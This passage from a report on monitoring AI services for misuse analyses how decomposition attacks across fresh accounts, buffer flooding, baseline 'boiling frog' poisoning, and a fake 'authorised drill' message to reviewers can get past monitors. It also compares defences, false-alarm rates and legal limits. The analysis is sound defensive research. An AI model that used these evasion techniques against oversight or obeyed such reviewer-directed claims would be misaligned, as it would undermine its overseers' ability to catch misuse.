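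Azarafrooz gives stability a 30% weight in the benchmark's overall score and assigns the full log a perfect 1.0 for it as a placeholder. The full log therefore scores higher overall than the buffer on both sets, 0.868 to 0.775 and 0.720 to 0.690. Azarafrooz says these totals can't be compared, and the recall and false-alarm figures are the better guide.

### How much weight the benchmark can bear

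With only 26 attacks, a few scenarios can change the results. On the harder set, the buffer reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and missed one that the full-log reader caught. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. This only suggests that the buffer reader is better, and Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every number as directional.

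The judge, both other readers and the rewriter are all Claude models. The rewriter kept trying until it fooled Sonnet 4.6, so the judge's losses are partly a result of how the test was designed. The full-log reader is the same model, so the same wording may have fooled it too, but might not fool another company's model. Nobody reworded the attacks to get past the buffer's filter, so the buffer reader had an easier test than the judge. The buffer reader also had its own instructions, and Azarafrooz leaves open how much of its lead came from them.

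Azarafrooz designed the benchmark, built the buffer and ran the tests alone. Azarafrooz also works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes an open-source plugin with a similar buffer. Both facts are reasons to want an outside replication before relying on the ranking. Other groups can run their own readers on the scenarios, which are public, but the code for the buffer and the evaluation isn't.

### Early fragments and floods

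A buffer must keep or discard each message when it arrives, before anyone knows which later messages it will combine with. In one attack plan in the benchmark, an engineer starts by asking which data sources the assistant can reach, and doesn't ask it to send data to an outside address until the sixth session. A filter that looks for unusual messages may discard the opening question. If the operator also has the full log and retention rules allow it, an investigator can retrieve the earlier messages once a later one raises suspicion.

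The full log caught only one attack that the buffer missed, in which the attacker changed identity between sessions. Azarafrooz says the rewording pushed the revealing messages too far down the ranking. But the buffer had room for all 25 messages in that scenario, so either the filter rejected some or the model misjudged what it read.

No attack in the benchmark could fill the buffer, because the longest has 40 messages. The design allows 50 to 500 sessions for an attack that hides a harmful message in a flood of harmless ones, but the released scenario has 22 messages. The test therefore shows how well filtering and ranking work, but almost nothing about what happens when a full buffer has to discard messages.

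When the buffer is full, it merges two similar entries into one and shows the model only the text of the heavier one. To choose which pair to merge, it divides the distance between two entries by their combined weight, so if two pairs are equally similar, the more suspicious pair merges first. A flood of unusual messages could therefore hide the wording of the ones that matter.

If the buffer kept a random sample of messages, an attacker could not control which ones stay. But if 50 slots hold a random sample of 500 messages, and five of those 500 are parts of an attack, the buffer has about a 41% chance of keeping at least one part and about a one in 120,000 chance of keeping all five. Reserving some slots for older messages would protect part of the early history but leave fewer slots for recent ones. Keeping a running score that decays over time alongside the buffer would also help, because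 a flood of messages that score above the baseline raises the running score even while it pushes evidence out of the buffer.

The attacker also writes much of the text that the monitor keeps. In some of the benchmark's attacks, the attacker ends by claiming that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill and asking the reviewer to ignore them. A reviewer that withdraws its alarm in response gets no credit for the detection. Azarafrooz considers the buffer safe from harmless-looking messages that form an instruction to the reviewer when joined together, but the buffer also passes on attackers' words, so it may only reduce the risk. Wang and colleagues tested a similar weakness by letting an attacker read the monitor's summary and its reasons for each refusal. The attacker then added an innocent explanation for each suspicious fact to the opening request, and the attack success rate rose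 from 8.3% to 25%.

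## Requests split across accounts that cannot be linked

The monitors in the previous section could link sessions from the same source. An attacker can prevent this by using a new account for each request.

Suppose a service receives three requests from three accounts:

- *A:* What security features do concert tickets have?
- *B:* How do I get sharp colours from a home printer?
- *C:* How do ticket resale sites work?

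*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar questions as an example of a hidden plan to sell fake tickets. The three accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers for that purpose, or to three people who never meet: a collector, someone printing wedding invitations and someone with a spare ticket.

In both worlds, the service records the same words from the same accounts at the same times, so any score it computes from that record is the same, and so is its decision. If it blocks C, it stops a forger in one world and turns away an innocent person in the other.

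Sun and colleagues prove that this holds for anything the service derives from the requests, including summaries, draft answers and a model's internal activity. The service can't learn from its past decisions either, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker.

The argument assumes that nothing in the record depends on who is behind the accounts. Real attackers may reuse phrases, send requests in quick succession or pay with the same card, which would make the two records differ. Several recent defences look for such traces in the text of the requests.

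### Grouping requests by content

A user's history helps when requests can be linked. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assumed that the service could trace every request to one user. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, and a language model reads them together. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Users who mixed in many harmless requests still drove up false alarms for every model tested.

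Without linkage, a monitor can group requests by what they say. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, do this across all accounts at once:

1. A standard monitor reads each request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding and puts it in the cluster of past conversations that it most resembles. If none is close enough, the system starts a new cluster.
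3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations. If enough of them have moderate scores and the highest scores add up to more than a threshold, the system calls for a review. A high score for the new request also triggers one.
4. A language model reads the new request beside the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

This is a cumulative score for a cluster instead of a source. The system compares each request with one average per cluster rather than with every past conversation, so about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

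Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks on cybersecurity exercises among ordinary conversations with coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the system caught 65.8% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, while a standard monitor caught 55% at the same rate. In a stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the system would interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Brown and colleagues say the system's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and attacks on a real service are probably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

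Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, using 1,159 user IDs. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attempt under different IDs. Unusual vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks several related clusters for each request.

Grouping requests by subject can miss related ones, since a question about printers doesn't resemble one about resale sites. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained an *encoder*, a model that produces embeddings, to place requests close together if they serve the same harmful purpose. TwinGate ignores accounts and blocks a new request if its purpose closely matches that of any earlier request.

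This rule alone would block a popular harmless question because its many copies resemble each other. TwinGate therefore uses a second encoder to compare literal meanings. If a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate gives it the same decision and skips the comparison of purposes.

TwinGate needs only one earlier match to block a request. Requiring three matches reduced recall from 77% to 51%, because many attacks ended before enough matching parts had arrived. With one match, attackers received an average of 1.65 answers before the first block. TwinGate also needs a large store of past requests, so the memory limits described in the previous section apply.

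Liao and colleagues use a similar encoder only to find related requests, and leave the decision to a language model. For each new request, the system retrieves up to five earlier ones that seem to serve the same purpose, and a guard model judges them together. Retrieving five earlier requests instead of one raised recall for all four guard models they tested.

| Defence | Test | Recall | False-alarm rate |
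|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Brown and colleagues | 10 harmless conversations per harmful one | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% of conversations |
| The same | 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 65.8% | 1.47% of conversations |
| TwinGate | Unseen tasks from a set of 3.62 million requests | Over 76% | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Retrieval, Liao and colleagues | Reworded parts of harmful and harmless tasks | 58.5–76.5% | Not reported |

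TwinGate's false-alarm rate looks far better than clustering's, but it is measured per request, not per conversation. If each request in a 20-request conversation has an independent 0.2% chance of a false block, about 4% of harmless conversations would contain at least one false block. TwinGate can process 1,700 requests a second, and at that speed a 0.2% false-alarm rate would block about 290,000 harmless requests a day.

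With retrieval, 86% to 95% of alarms were correct at the test's base rate, depending on the guard model. Better retrieval might not raise recall much, because the guard models missed 22% to 38% of cases even when the researchers gave them five genuine parts of the same task.

Similar requests made for other purposes reduced retrieval accuracy the most. In a collection that included 50,000 real user queries, the top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when the researchers added five similar requests from other tasks for each request. A busy service constantly receives such similar requests from unrelated users.

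### The best that any defender could do

To work out what perfect technology could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender with the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and an exact list of the accounts that the service can link. It also knows exactly what each request would contribute to each harmful task. The only thing it doesn't know is who will combine the answers. No real defence that works from the same record can do better, because the ideal defender could ignore its extra knowledge and copy that defence.

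Suppose an attacker needs the answers to three requests, A, B and C, and that 20 harmless users also ask for A, 50 for B and 10 for C. If the attacker's requests look like everyone else's, the defender can be sure of stopping the attack only by blocking everyone who asks for one of the three. Blocking C refuses the fewest harmless requests, ten. If the defender is willing to refuse only five on average, it can toss a coin once and block all requests for C on heads, which stops the attack half the time.

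In general, the lowest possible rate of successful attacks is

1 − B / D, but never below zero,

where B is the average number of harmless requests that the defender is willing to block, and D is the number of harmless requests for the least popular piece. With several tasks, D is the sum over all of them. The formula assumes one attempt at each piece and no overlap between the requests that different tasks need.

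The defender blocks fewer harmless requests if harmless users return in recognisable groups. Suppose all ten harmless requests for C come from one ticket agency that has used the same account for years. The defender can block the first request for C from any unfamiliar account. This rule would stop the attacker's new account and would block the agency only once, when its account was new. But if ten strangers each ask once from a new account, the rule blocks all ten.

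Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes for a set of 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. If harmless users return in stable groups, full protection blocks 0.80% of those requests, or one per task. If every harmless user arrives through a new account, it blocks 17.54%, or 1,998 requests.

They also generated hundreds of groupings between these extremes and limited the defender to blocking 1% of the harmless requests. The median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of groupings had rates between 36% and 91%. Public data doesn't show which grouping real traffic resembles. In all these calculations the attacker tries each piece only once, but repeated attempts remove the favourable case.

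### A test of ten policies

The 91 tasks are synthetic programming exercises, each with a forbidden goal, and the researchers ran them only in an isolated environment. The protected service refuses each task when it arrives whole, and the attacker's own model can't complete it alone. But the service answers each part when it arrives separately, and the combined answers work. The tasks need 365 parts in all.

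For every piece, the researchers generated requests that ask for the same function in a harmless setting, and ran the resulting code to check that it did the same job. These are the 11,393 *matched* requests. They then kept all the text fixed and varied which request's answer went to the attacker, so no policy could succeed by recognising an attacker's style.

Each policy could block at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The researchers chose the thresholds on separate tasks. The ten policies range from no defence to an exact record of which pieces the service has handed out. The table gives the results for the main test, with one attempt at each piece.

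| Policy | Successful attacks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Guard model on the current request | 100% | 0% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Summary of earlier requests, judged with the current one | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Language model given earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.4% | 1.38% |
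| List of pieces handed out, judged by a language model | 100% | 0% |
| List of pieces handed out, recognised by similarity | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact list of pieces handed out to all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |

All ten stayed within the limit on blocking unrelated requests, but four blocked too many matched ones. Of the six that met both limits, only the summary stopped any attacks, about one in forty.

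TwinGate and clustering let every attack through partly because their thresholds were too high to block any matched request. Lower thresholds would have blocked attackers and innocent users about equally. Across 1,381 combinations of policy and threshold tested on a further set of tasks, the median policy blocked attack requests at only 1.03 times the rate of matched ones.

Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for a needed piece from unrelated requests with an AUC of at least 0.969, but they could not tell an attacker's request from a matched one. Several seemed to at first, because the matched requests began with a standard passage that the attack requests lacked. When the researchers deleted that passage, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, close to guessing.

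The exact list stopped every attack when it covered all accounts together, but it also blocked 22.3% of matched requests because it combined the questions of strangers. Keeping a separate list for each account blocked no harmless requests, but it stopped no attacks because the attacker used a fresh account for each piece.

The test shows how hard protection is if attackers closely resemble other users, but not how close the resemblance is in practice, because the researchers built it into the test. The difficulty also depends on how many other people want the same pieces. On the further set of tasks, the summary policy cut successful attacks to about 40% when there was one matched request for each attack request. With about twelve matched requests, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through. A task that needs a rarely requested piece is therefore easier to protect.

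### Why the positive results can also be right

The two-worlds argument doesn't apply to Brown and colleagues' 2025 monitor, which had the information that the ideal defender lacks. All of a user's requests were in one history, so the monitor had access to all the answers that the attacker would combine.

The 2026 clustering test spread attacks over separate accounts, but one program wrote all the parts of each attack, while the harmless conversations came from other kinds of work. The parts could therefore resemble each other more than they resembled the surrounding traffic, which would help a monitor link them. The test measured how well the monitor finds such traces, whereas Sun and colleagues removed them.

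The studies also measure false alarms differently. A service's overall rate of false blocks is

s × M + (1 − s) × U,

where s is the share of harmless requests that ask for a piece some attack needs, M is the share of those that the service blocks, and U is the share of all other harmless requests that it blocks. If s is one in a thousand, a monitor could block every such request and nothing else, and its overall rate would be only 0.1%. That is better than TwinGate's reported rate, but it is a hundred times the 1% limit that Sun and colleagues set for matched requests. The people it blocked might be security engineers who can no longer do their jobs.

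TwinGate's harmless test requests came from general collections of instructions and included parts of harmless tasks. They did not include a set of innocent requests for the same pieces that the attackers wanted, so its low false-alarm rate is weak evidence of how often it would flag people with a legitimate need for one of those pieces.

The two tests count successful attacks in similar ways if the attacker tries each part only once. TwinGate counts an attack as caught if it blocks any part, and in the 91 tasks every part is necessary, so one block also makes the attempt fail. The measures differ if the attacker can retry, because a caught attack may still succeed later.

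Some of TwinGate's poor result in the 91-task test may have causes other than the theoretical limit. The researchers trained it on general harmful requests, not programming tasks, and the version they tested truncated long requests. When its threshold was low enough to block attacks while staying within the limit for matched requests, it also blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. A version trained for programming might block less unrelated traffic, but it still couldn't identify who would combine the answers.

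### Making accounts harder to replace

A service can avoid the two-worlds problem by getting information from outside the requests, or by limiting what people can do with the answers.

Investigators sometimes link activity after the fact. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic identified the misuse in the GTG-1002 espionage case, described in the previous section, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. They take another example from an OpenAI threat report of February 2025, about people who used language models at each step of fraudulent job applications. An investigator can spend days on such a case, but the attacker already has the answers by the time the investigator closes the accounts. A live monitor has to decide before the user gets an answer.

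*Verified identity* would make linking accounts more reliable from the start. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur named attacks in which one party poses as many, and showed that they are always possible under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. An AI company can be that authority for its own service, for example by checking passports, though this reduces users' privacy. But the company still wouldn't know what users will do with the answers. Three people who agreed to pool their answers would all pass the check, and so would one person who sent each request to a different company, unless the companies compared their records.

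A *price* for new accounts makes starting again expensive. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), which models a community where anyone can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. Cooperation can survive there if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have earned trust, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in their model. The ideal defender, who blocks unfamiliar accounts, treats newcomers in much the same way. An entry fee lets a community treat newcomers well but keeps out people who can't afford it.

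The 91 tasks need about four pieces each. If an account costs $20, an attacker who uses a new one for every piece pays about $80 per task, while an honest user pays $20 once. The extra cost might deter someone who is just curious, but not a criminal who expects to make thousands of dollars.

A *waiting period* costs no money, but it delays every honest newcomer and does little against a patient attacker, who can open accounts months ahead and leave them idle. Friedman and Resnick also propose a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. The service would know that each person has only one account without knowing who the person is, but someone would still have to make sure that nobody gets two.

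*Authorisation* puts the burden only on people who ask for something sensitive. For example, a service could answer certain questions about breaking into computers only for staff of registered security firms. This would let the service recognise harmless users. In Sun and colleagues' calculation, being able to recognise them cut the loss caused by full protection from 17.54% to 0.80%. Researchers without an employer to vouch for them would lose access, and a registered user could still pass answers on.

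Authorisation also works only if at least one necessary piece is unusual enough to restrict. A service could reasonably ask for credentials before it helps someone test a bank's defences, but not before it explains how to use a printer. For some programming tasks, it could instead run the code in its own restricted environment and return only the result, so the user never receives code to combine with other pieces. A developer who needs the code itself would have to get it elsewhere.

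## False alarms when every source has a long history

A service that can link each user's requests ends up with a long history for everyone. Nearly all of these histories are harmless, so even with a low false-alarm rate, the service can flag far more honest users than attackers.

### Two calculations

The chat firewall described earlier had a recall of 90.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1.20%. Suppose it handles a million conversations, of which one in 10,000 is an attack.

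- It flags about 91 of the 100 attacks.
- It also flags about 12,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations.

If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, only about 0.75% of the flagged conversations are attacks, or one in 133. In Corll's test the figure was 81.5%, which *Peak + Accumulation* cites as a sign that the phrase list is specific enough for production use, but attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations in that test. For half the alarms to be correct at one attack in 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

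Repeated checks on the same source cause a separate problem. If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless submissions, the chance that a harmless source with 1,000 submissions gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

| Harmless submissions | Expected flags | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 99% |

To keep the chance of any false alarm at 1% for a source with 1,000 submissions, the check's false-alarm rate would have to be a hundred times lower, at 0.001% per submission.

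The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they probably cluster. Someone who writes crime fiction may set off the same rule every week, while someone who asks for recipes never does. Fewer harmless users would then get a flag, but those who did would get many.

### Counting flags fairly

Suppose a service acts on any source with five flags, and flags never expire. A harmless source with 1,000 submissions has about a 0.4% chance of reaching five. With 5,000 submissions, the chance is 56%. The score therefore penalises the most active sources, and any source that keeps submitting long enough will reach the limit. Letting flags expire helps people who have used a service for years, but not those who use it heavily now.

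The obvious correction is to divide by volume. The table compares three invented sources, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per submission.

| Source | Submissions | Flags | Flags per 1,000 submissions | Chance of at least that many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy and harmless | 5,000 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| New and harmless | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Busy and hiding an attack | 5,000 | 15 | 3 | 0.02% |

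The raw count makes the busy harmless source look more suspicious than the new one. Dividing by volume corrects this, but gives the new source a score more than thirty times as high as the attacker's. Corll's firewall has the same problem because it scores the share of suspicious turns.

The last column compares each source's flags with the number expected by chance, and it ranks the attacker first. If the service acts when the probability of getting that many flags by chance is below 0.1%, a source with ten submissions reaches the limit at its second flag and one with 5,000 at its fourteenth. This is fairer, but an attacker can still get more flagged submissions past the limit by using a busy source. The source with 5,000 submissions would get about five false alarms anyway, so an attacker could typically add eight flagged submissions without reaching the limit.

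The expected number of flags also depends on a person's work, because a security engineer will set off more rules than an accountant. Some security teams therefore compare a user's total with those of colleagues in the same business unit, one of the rules listed in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*

### How high to set the alarm level

A CUSUM avoids part of this problem by subtracting a baseline from each score. But a run of slightly high scores will eventually push a harmless source's total over any alarm level. Operators can choose the level based on the average time they want between false alarms.

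The table uses the invented scores from the section on agents' actions. Harmless events average 0.43 and attack events 0.48, both with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the monitor subtracts 0.455 from each score. The table's figures come from a standard approximation.

| Alarm level | Harmless events between false alarms | Attack events before an alarm | False alarms per 100,000 harmless events |
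|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,300 | 5 | 77 |
| 0.15 | 21,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 340,000 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 5.4 million | 11 | 0.02 |

Raising the level by 0.05 delays detection by about two events and makes false alarms about sixteen times rarer. If a service receives 100,000 events a day and its staff can investigate five alarms a day, it should set the level at about 0.15.

At that level, a harmless source with ten events a day has a false alarm once every 5.7 years on average. The time between false alarms varies widely, and about one such source in six would have one in its first year. A source with 1,000 events a day would have one every three weeks.

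The operator can protect the busier source by giving it a higher alarm level. A level of about 0.23 would bring its average time to a false alarm back to 5.7 years and delay detection by only about three events, or four minutes at that source's pace. But someone who takes over a busy account would also get those three extra events before being detected.

These calculations assume that harmless scores are independent. If a user spends an afternoon testing a company's defences, many high scores arrive together, and false alarms come sooner than the table predicts. It is safer to run the monitor on old harmless records and count the alarms.

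### Ranking the alerts of a security team

Companies' security software often raises more alerts than analysts can read. *Risk-based alerting* adds up the alerts about one user or machine within a time window, so analysts can start with the most suspicious activity. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, from September 2026, tests five hypotheses about which alerts are most likely to come from an attack. The researchers ranked all alerts by risk instead of setting an alarm level, so analysts could work down the list until they ran out of time.

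The table gives the average AUC for each hypothesis with its best window, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| An alert is more likely to be real if | Window | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Many different kinds of alert occur around it | One hour | 0.87 |
| Many alerts occur around it | One minute | 0.81 |
| The rule that raised it has a high severity level | None | 0.72 |
| Alerts of its kind come at irregular times | One day | 0.57 |
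| Alerts of its kind are rare | One day | 0.48 |
| Weighted mix of all five | As above | 0.92 |

The results for irregular timing and rarity could easily be due to chance. Rarity fails because one attack can set off thousands of identical alerts. In one dataset, 31% of all alerts were web server errors from an attack, in two short bursts. Leaving both hypotheses out of the mix made almost no difference.

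The data were eight sets of alerts from five environments. Only one set recorded the ordinary activity of a real company, whose network the researchers attacked themselves. The others came from test networks, mostly with simulated users. For each set, the researchers set the weights in the mix using the other seven, which is a fairer test than tuning and testing on the same data. But some sets came from the same environment, so the test wasn't fully independent.

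Ranking alerts by the mix could greatly reduce how much analysts have to read. In the set with the smallest share of attacks, 44 of 9,186 alerts were real, and the top 10% of the ranking contained 43 of them. The top 10% would contain an average of 28.6 if alerts were ranked by severity alone. An analyst reading in random order would have to read about 96% of the list to find 43, so the ranking cuts the reading by roughly nine tenths. In another set, the top 10% contained 50 of 51 real alerts, compared with 7.7 for severity. However, most of the alerts at the top can still be false. In the first set, the analyst would read 876 false alerts to find the 43 real ones.

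These were two of the best results. On the four shortest sets, the AUC of the mix ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The study also measured only the order of the alerts, not analysts' working time, and assumed that every alert takes the same time to check. Some security teams have reported large savings, including an 80% drop in alerts, but these reports are anecdotal.

The best results also depend on alerts that arrive after the one being scored. With a one-hour window, the final score comes half an hour after the alert. Using only earlier alerts lowered the average AUC of the mix from 0.92 to 0.75. A system that has to block an action immediately can't use the later alerts.

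The study is weak evidence about slow attacks. Its longest window was one day, and seven of the eight sets covered less than a week. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who leaves a few days between steps would keep both the number and the variety of alerts low.

### What happens if the baseline moves

When false alarms increase, an operator may want to refit the baseline to recent traffic. This makes sense if people's behaviour has changed. But if an attacker is sending some of that traffic, the new baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

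Suppose the system updates its baseline after each accepted value:

new baseline = old baseline + a × (new value − old baseline)

Here a is the fraction of the gap between a new score and the baseline that the baseline moves. If the system accepts scores up to d above the baseline, one submission can raise the baseline by at most a × d. With a = 0.01 and d = 0.07, that is 0.0007. An attacker who wants a score of 0.90 to pass must raise the baseline from 0.43 to 0.83, which takes 572 submissions. The system accepts each one because its score is never more than 0.07 above the current baseline.

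*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that compares each new value with the average of the last n, so a is 1/n. It shows that the number of submissions an attacker needs grows in proportion to the shift in that average. If the detector keeps every value, each new one moves the average less, and the number of submissions grows exponentially with the shift. In the example, shifting a detector that starts with 100 values and discards none would take about 30,000 submissions instead of 572. But that detector would also adapt slowly to honest changes.

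Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic puts a ceiling on the shift, because harmless values keep pulling the baseline back. If the attacker supplies a share s of the values, and the system accepts all the harmless ones, the average shift can't exceed

d × s / (1 − s).

With d = 0.07, an attacker who supplies 5% of the values can raise the baseline by less than 0.004. If the attacker supplies half the values, the limit is 0.07.

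A baseline fitted to many sources is therefore hard to move, but an attacker can easily move one fitted only to their own account because they supply every value. However, an individual baseline is also a good way to avoid penalising someone whose ordinary work looks suspicious. A compromise is to give each source its own baseline but limit how far it can move from the baselines of similar users.

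Kloft and Laskov also show that a limit on false alarms restricts the attacker. Their detector flags values that are too far from the average in any direction, so moving the average makes it flag some normal values. An increase in false alarms can therefore be a sign of manipulation, and refitting the baseline then could help the attacker. A detector that flags only high scores wouldn't give this warning, because raising its baseline makes false alarms rarer.

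### The boiling frog experiments

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) ran the best-known experiments on shifted baselines, in *ANTIDOTE*. They named their attack after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice slowly heating water. The experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the attack applies to any detector that keeps learning from unchecked data.

The detector monitored traffic on Abilene, an American research network. It used *principal component analysis* (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic on different links varies together, and raised an alarm when traffic didn't fit those patterns. The attacker planned a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic, and prepared for it by adding traffic along the route the attack would take. This made large swings in traffic on that route look normal to the detector.

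Before any manipulation, the detector missed 3.67% of attacks. When the attacker raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% for one week, it missed 28%. In the boiling frog version, the operator retrained the detector every week and removed anything the previous week's detector had flagged. When the attacker increased the traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all attacks after three weeks. With weekly increases of 15%, it missed more than 70%.

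Removing flagged data helped little because the detector rejected only about 5% of the added traffic when the increases were small. The gradual attack used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work reliably from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic should have been an easy case for the detector. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had already reported that giving the detector more patterns to learn didn't protect it.

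Ordinary PCA measures spread by standard deviation, which a few extreme values can distort. The paper's remedy, also called ANTIDOTE, instead uses the *median absolute deviation*, the middle value of the distances from the median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If the 5 becomes 100, the standard deviation rises to 43.6, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its threshold using medians. The paper reports that ANTIDOTE performed far better than ordinary PCA under manipulation and about as well without it.

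Like a median of ratings, this remedy works best when only a minority of the values are manipulated. It would give much less protection to a baseline fitted to one attacker's account.

Later papers studied similar problems in other systems. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) examined systems that estimate the network distance between computers. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) found that a robust form of PCA detected attacks better than ordinary PCA when tuned for that purpose, but did less well with the usual settings. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied the problem in neural networks that learn what normal data looks like and keep training on new data.

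### Warnings, delays, reviews and blocks

A service can respond to an alarm with something milder than a block. In the first calculation, the firewall flagged about 132 harmless conversations for every attack. The table shows how much time different responses would take if each conversation belonged to a different person. The times are invented.

| Response | Cost of 132 false alarms |
|---|---|
| A warning that takes ten seconds to read | 22 minutes of reading in total |
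| A one-hour delay | 132 hours of waiting |
| A five-minute human review | 11 hours of staff time, and a stranger reads 132 private conversations |
| A block | 132 people lose an answer or, at worst, their account |

A *warning* does little harm to honest users, but an attacker can ignore it and learn which submissions attracted attention. It may also fail to help people who are being misled. Li and colleagues cite research in which seeing opposing views increased political polarisation, and argue that researchers should test interventions as well as detectors.

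A *delay* gives the system time to collect more evidence, which made a large difference in the study of security alerts. It barely hinders a patient attacker, but an hour may matter a great deal to someone with an urgent problem.

*Human review* can prevent many wrong blocks. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks that reach them and mistake 1% of the harmless conversations for attacks. They would block 82 of the 91 attacks and 120 of the 12,000 false alarms in the first calculation. That is about 1.5 wrong blocks for each attack blocked, instead of 132. But at five minutes each, the reviews would take about 1,000 hours. The result would be worse if reviewers tended to misjudge the same conversations as the firewall.

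The harm a block does depends on what the service blocks. Someone who loses one answer can rephrase the question, but someone who loses an account may also lose saved work and a reputation built over years. They may have a legal right to appeal, but a successful appeal doesn't return the time they lost. Active users are also more likely to have collected a false flag, so a service shouldn't close an account over a single flag.

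Li and colleagues argue that stricter measures need stronger evidence of likely harm, and that a service can test reversible measures while the evidence is still uncertain. With a cumulative score, for example, a service could delay a sensitive request at a moderate score, ask for a review at a higher one, and block only after a person has confirmed the problem.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some groups. Corll's false alarms came from particular kinds of conversation, such as role play. If all 121 had come from a group of people who account for 2% of harmless conversations, that group's false-alarm rate would be 60%, even though the overall rate is 1.2%. The same people would also be flagged repeatedly, so their scores would keep rising.

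Corll's breakdown is by topic, so it doesn't show whether the firewall wrongly flags people of a particular age, language or background more often than others. A service could check by comparing false-alarm rates between groups, but it would need a large sample. Corll's test produced only 121 false alarms, so splitting them among twenty groups would leave about six in each, too few for a reliable comparison.

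## Privacy and legal limits on keeping a source's history

Improving a monitor often requires knowing more about the people being monitored. A score that covers six months requires six months of records, which can include what people tell AI assistants about their illnesses, politics and trouble at work. To compare false-alarm rates between groups, a service would have to record which group each user belongs to.

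Li and colleagues point out that detecting a pattern can require sensitive history, and warn against treating safety as a reason for unlimited surveillance. They also note that details someone shares for separate tasks can reveal more in combination. Suppose a user asks about a drug's side effects in March, about sick pay in April, and in June about how to break bad news to a manager. No message names an illness, but a model that reads all three could probably infer the illness. A monitor for mosaic attacks combines questions like this on purpose, and it has to do so for every user because it can't identify attackers beforehand.

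### A cumulative score written into law

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The platform must warn the user first, and the suspension can last only for a reasonable period. To decide whether someone has reached this point, the platform must consider at least four things:

- the number of manifestly illegal items in a given period
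- their share of everything the user posted in that period
- how serious the misuse and its consequences are
- the user's intention, where the platform can identify it

These factors could make up a cumulative score, but the act sets no weights or threshold. Each platform chooses its own and must explain its policy, with examples, in its terms of service.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
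| Who runs it | A shop that uploads listings in bulk | A man with a grudge against a journalist |
| Posts in three months | 4,000 | 10 |
| Manifestly illegal posts | 8 obvious counterfeits | 6 death threats |
| Share | 0.2% | 60% |
| Apparent intention | Careless, removed them when told | Deliberate, carried on after a warning |

If the platform only counted items, it would suspend the shop first. Using only the share would lead it to suspend the man instead, but he could avoid that by posting 2,990 harmless messages, which would lower his share to 0.2% as well. Article 23 also requires the platform to consider that he made six death threats and ignored a warning, so he remains the clearer case for suspension. The shop might get a warning, and if it then uploaded another batch of counterfeits, carelessness would be a weaker excuse.

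To work out the share, the platform needs a count of each user's harmless posts, but it doesn't need to keep their text. Article 23 has a similar rule for people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports about others, which matters because false reports can also come in large numbers.

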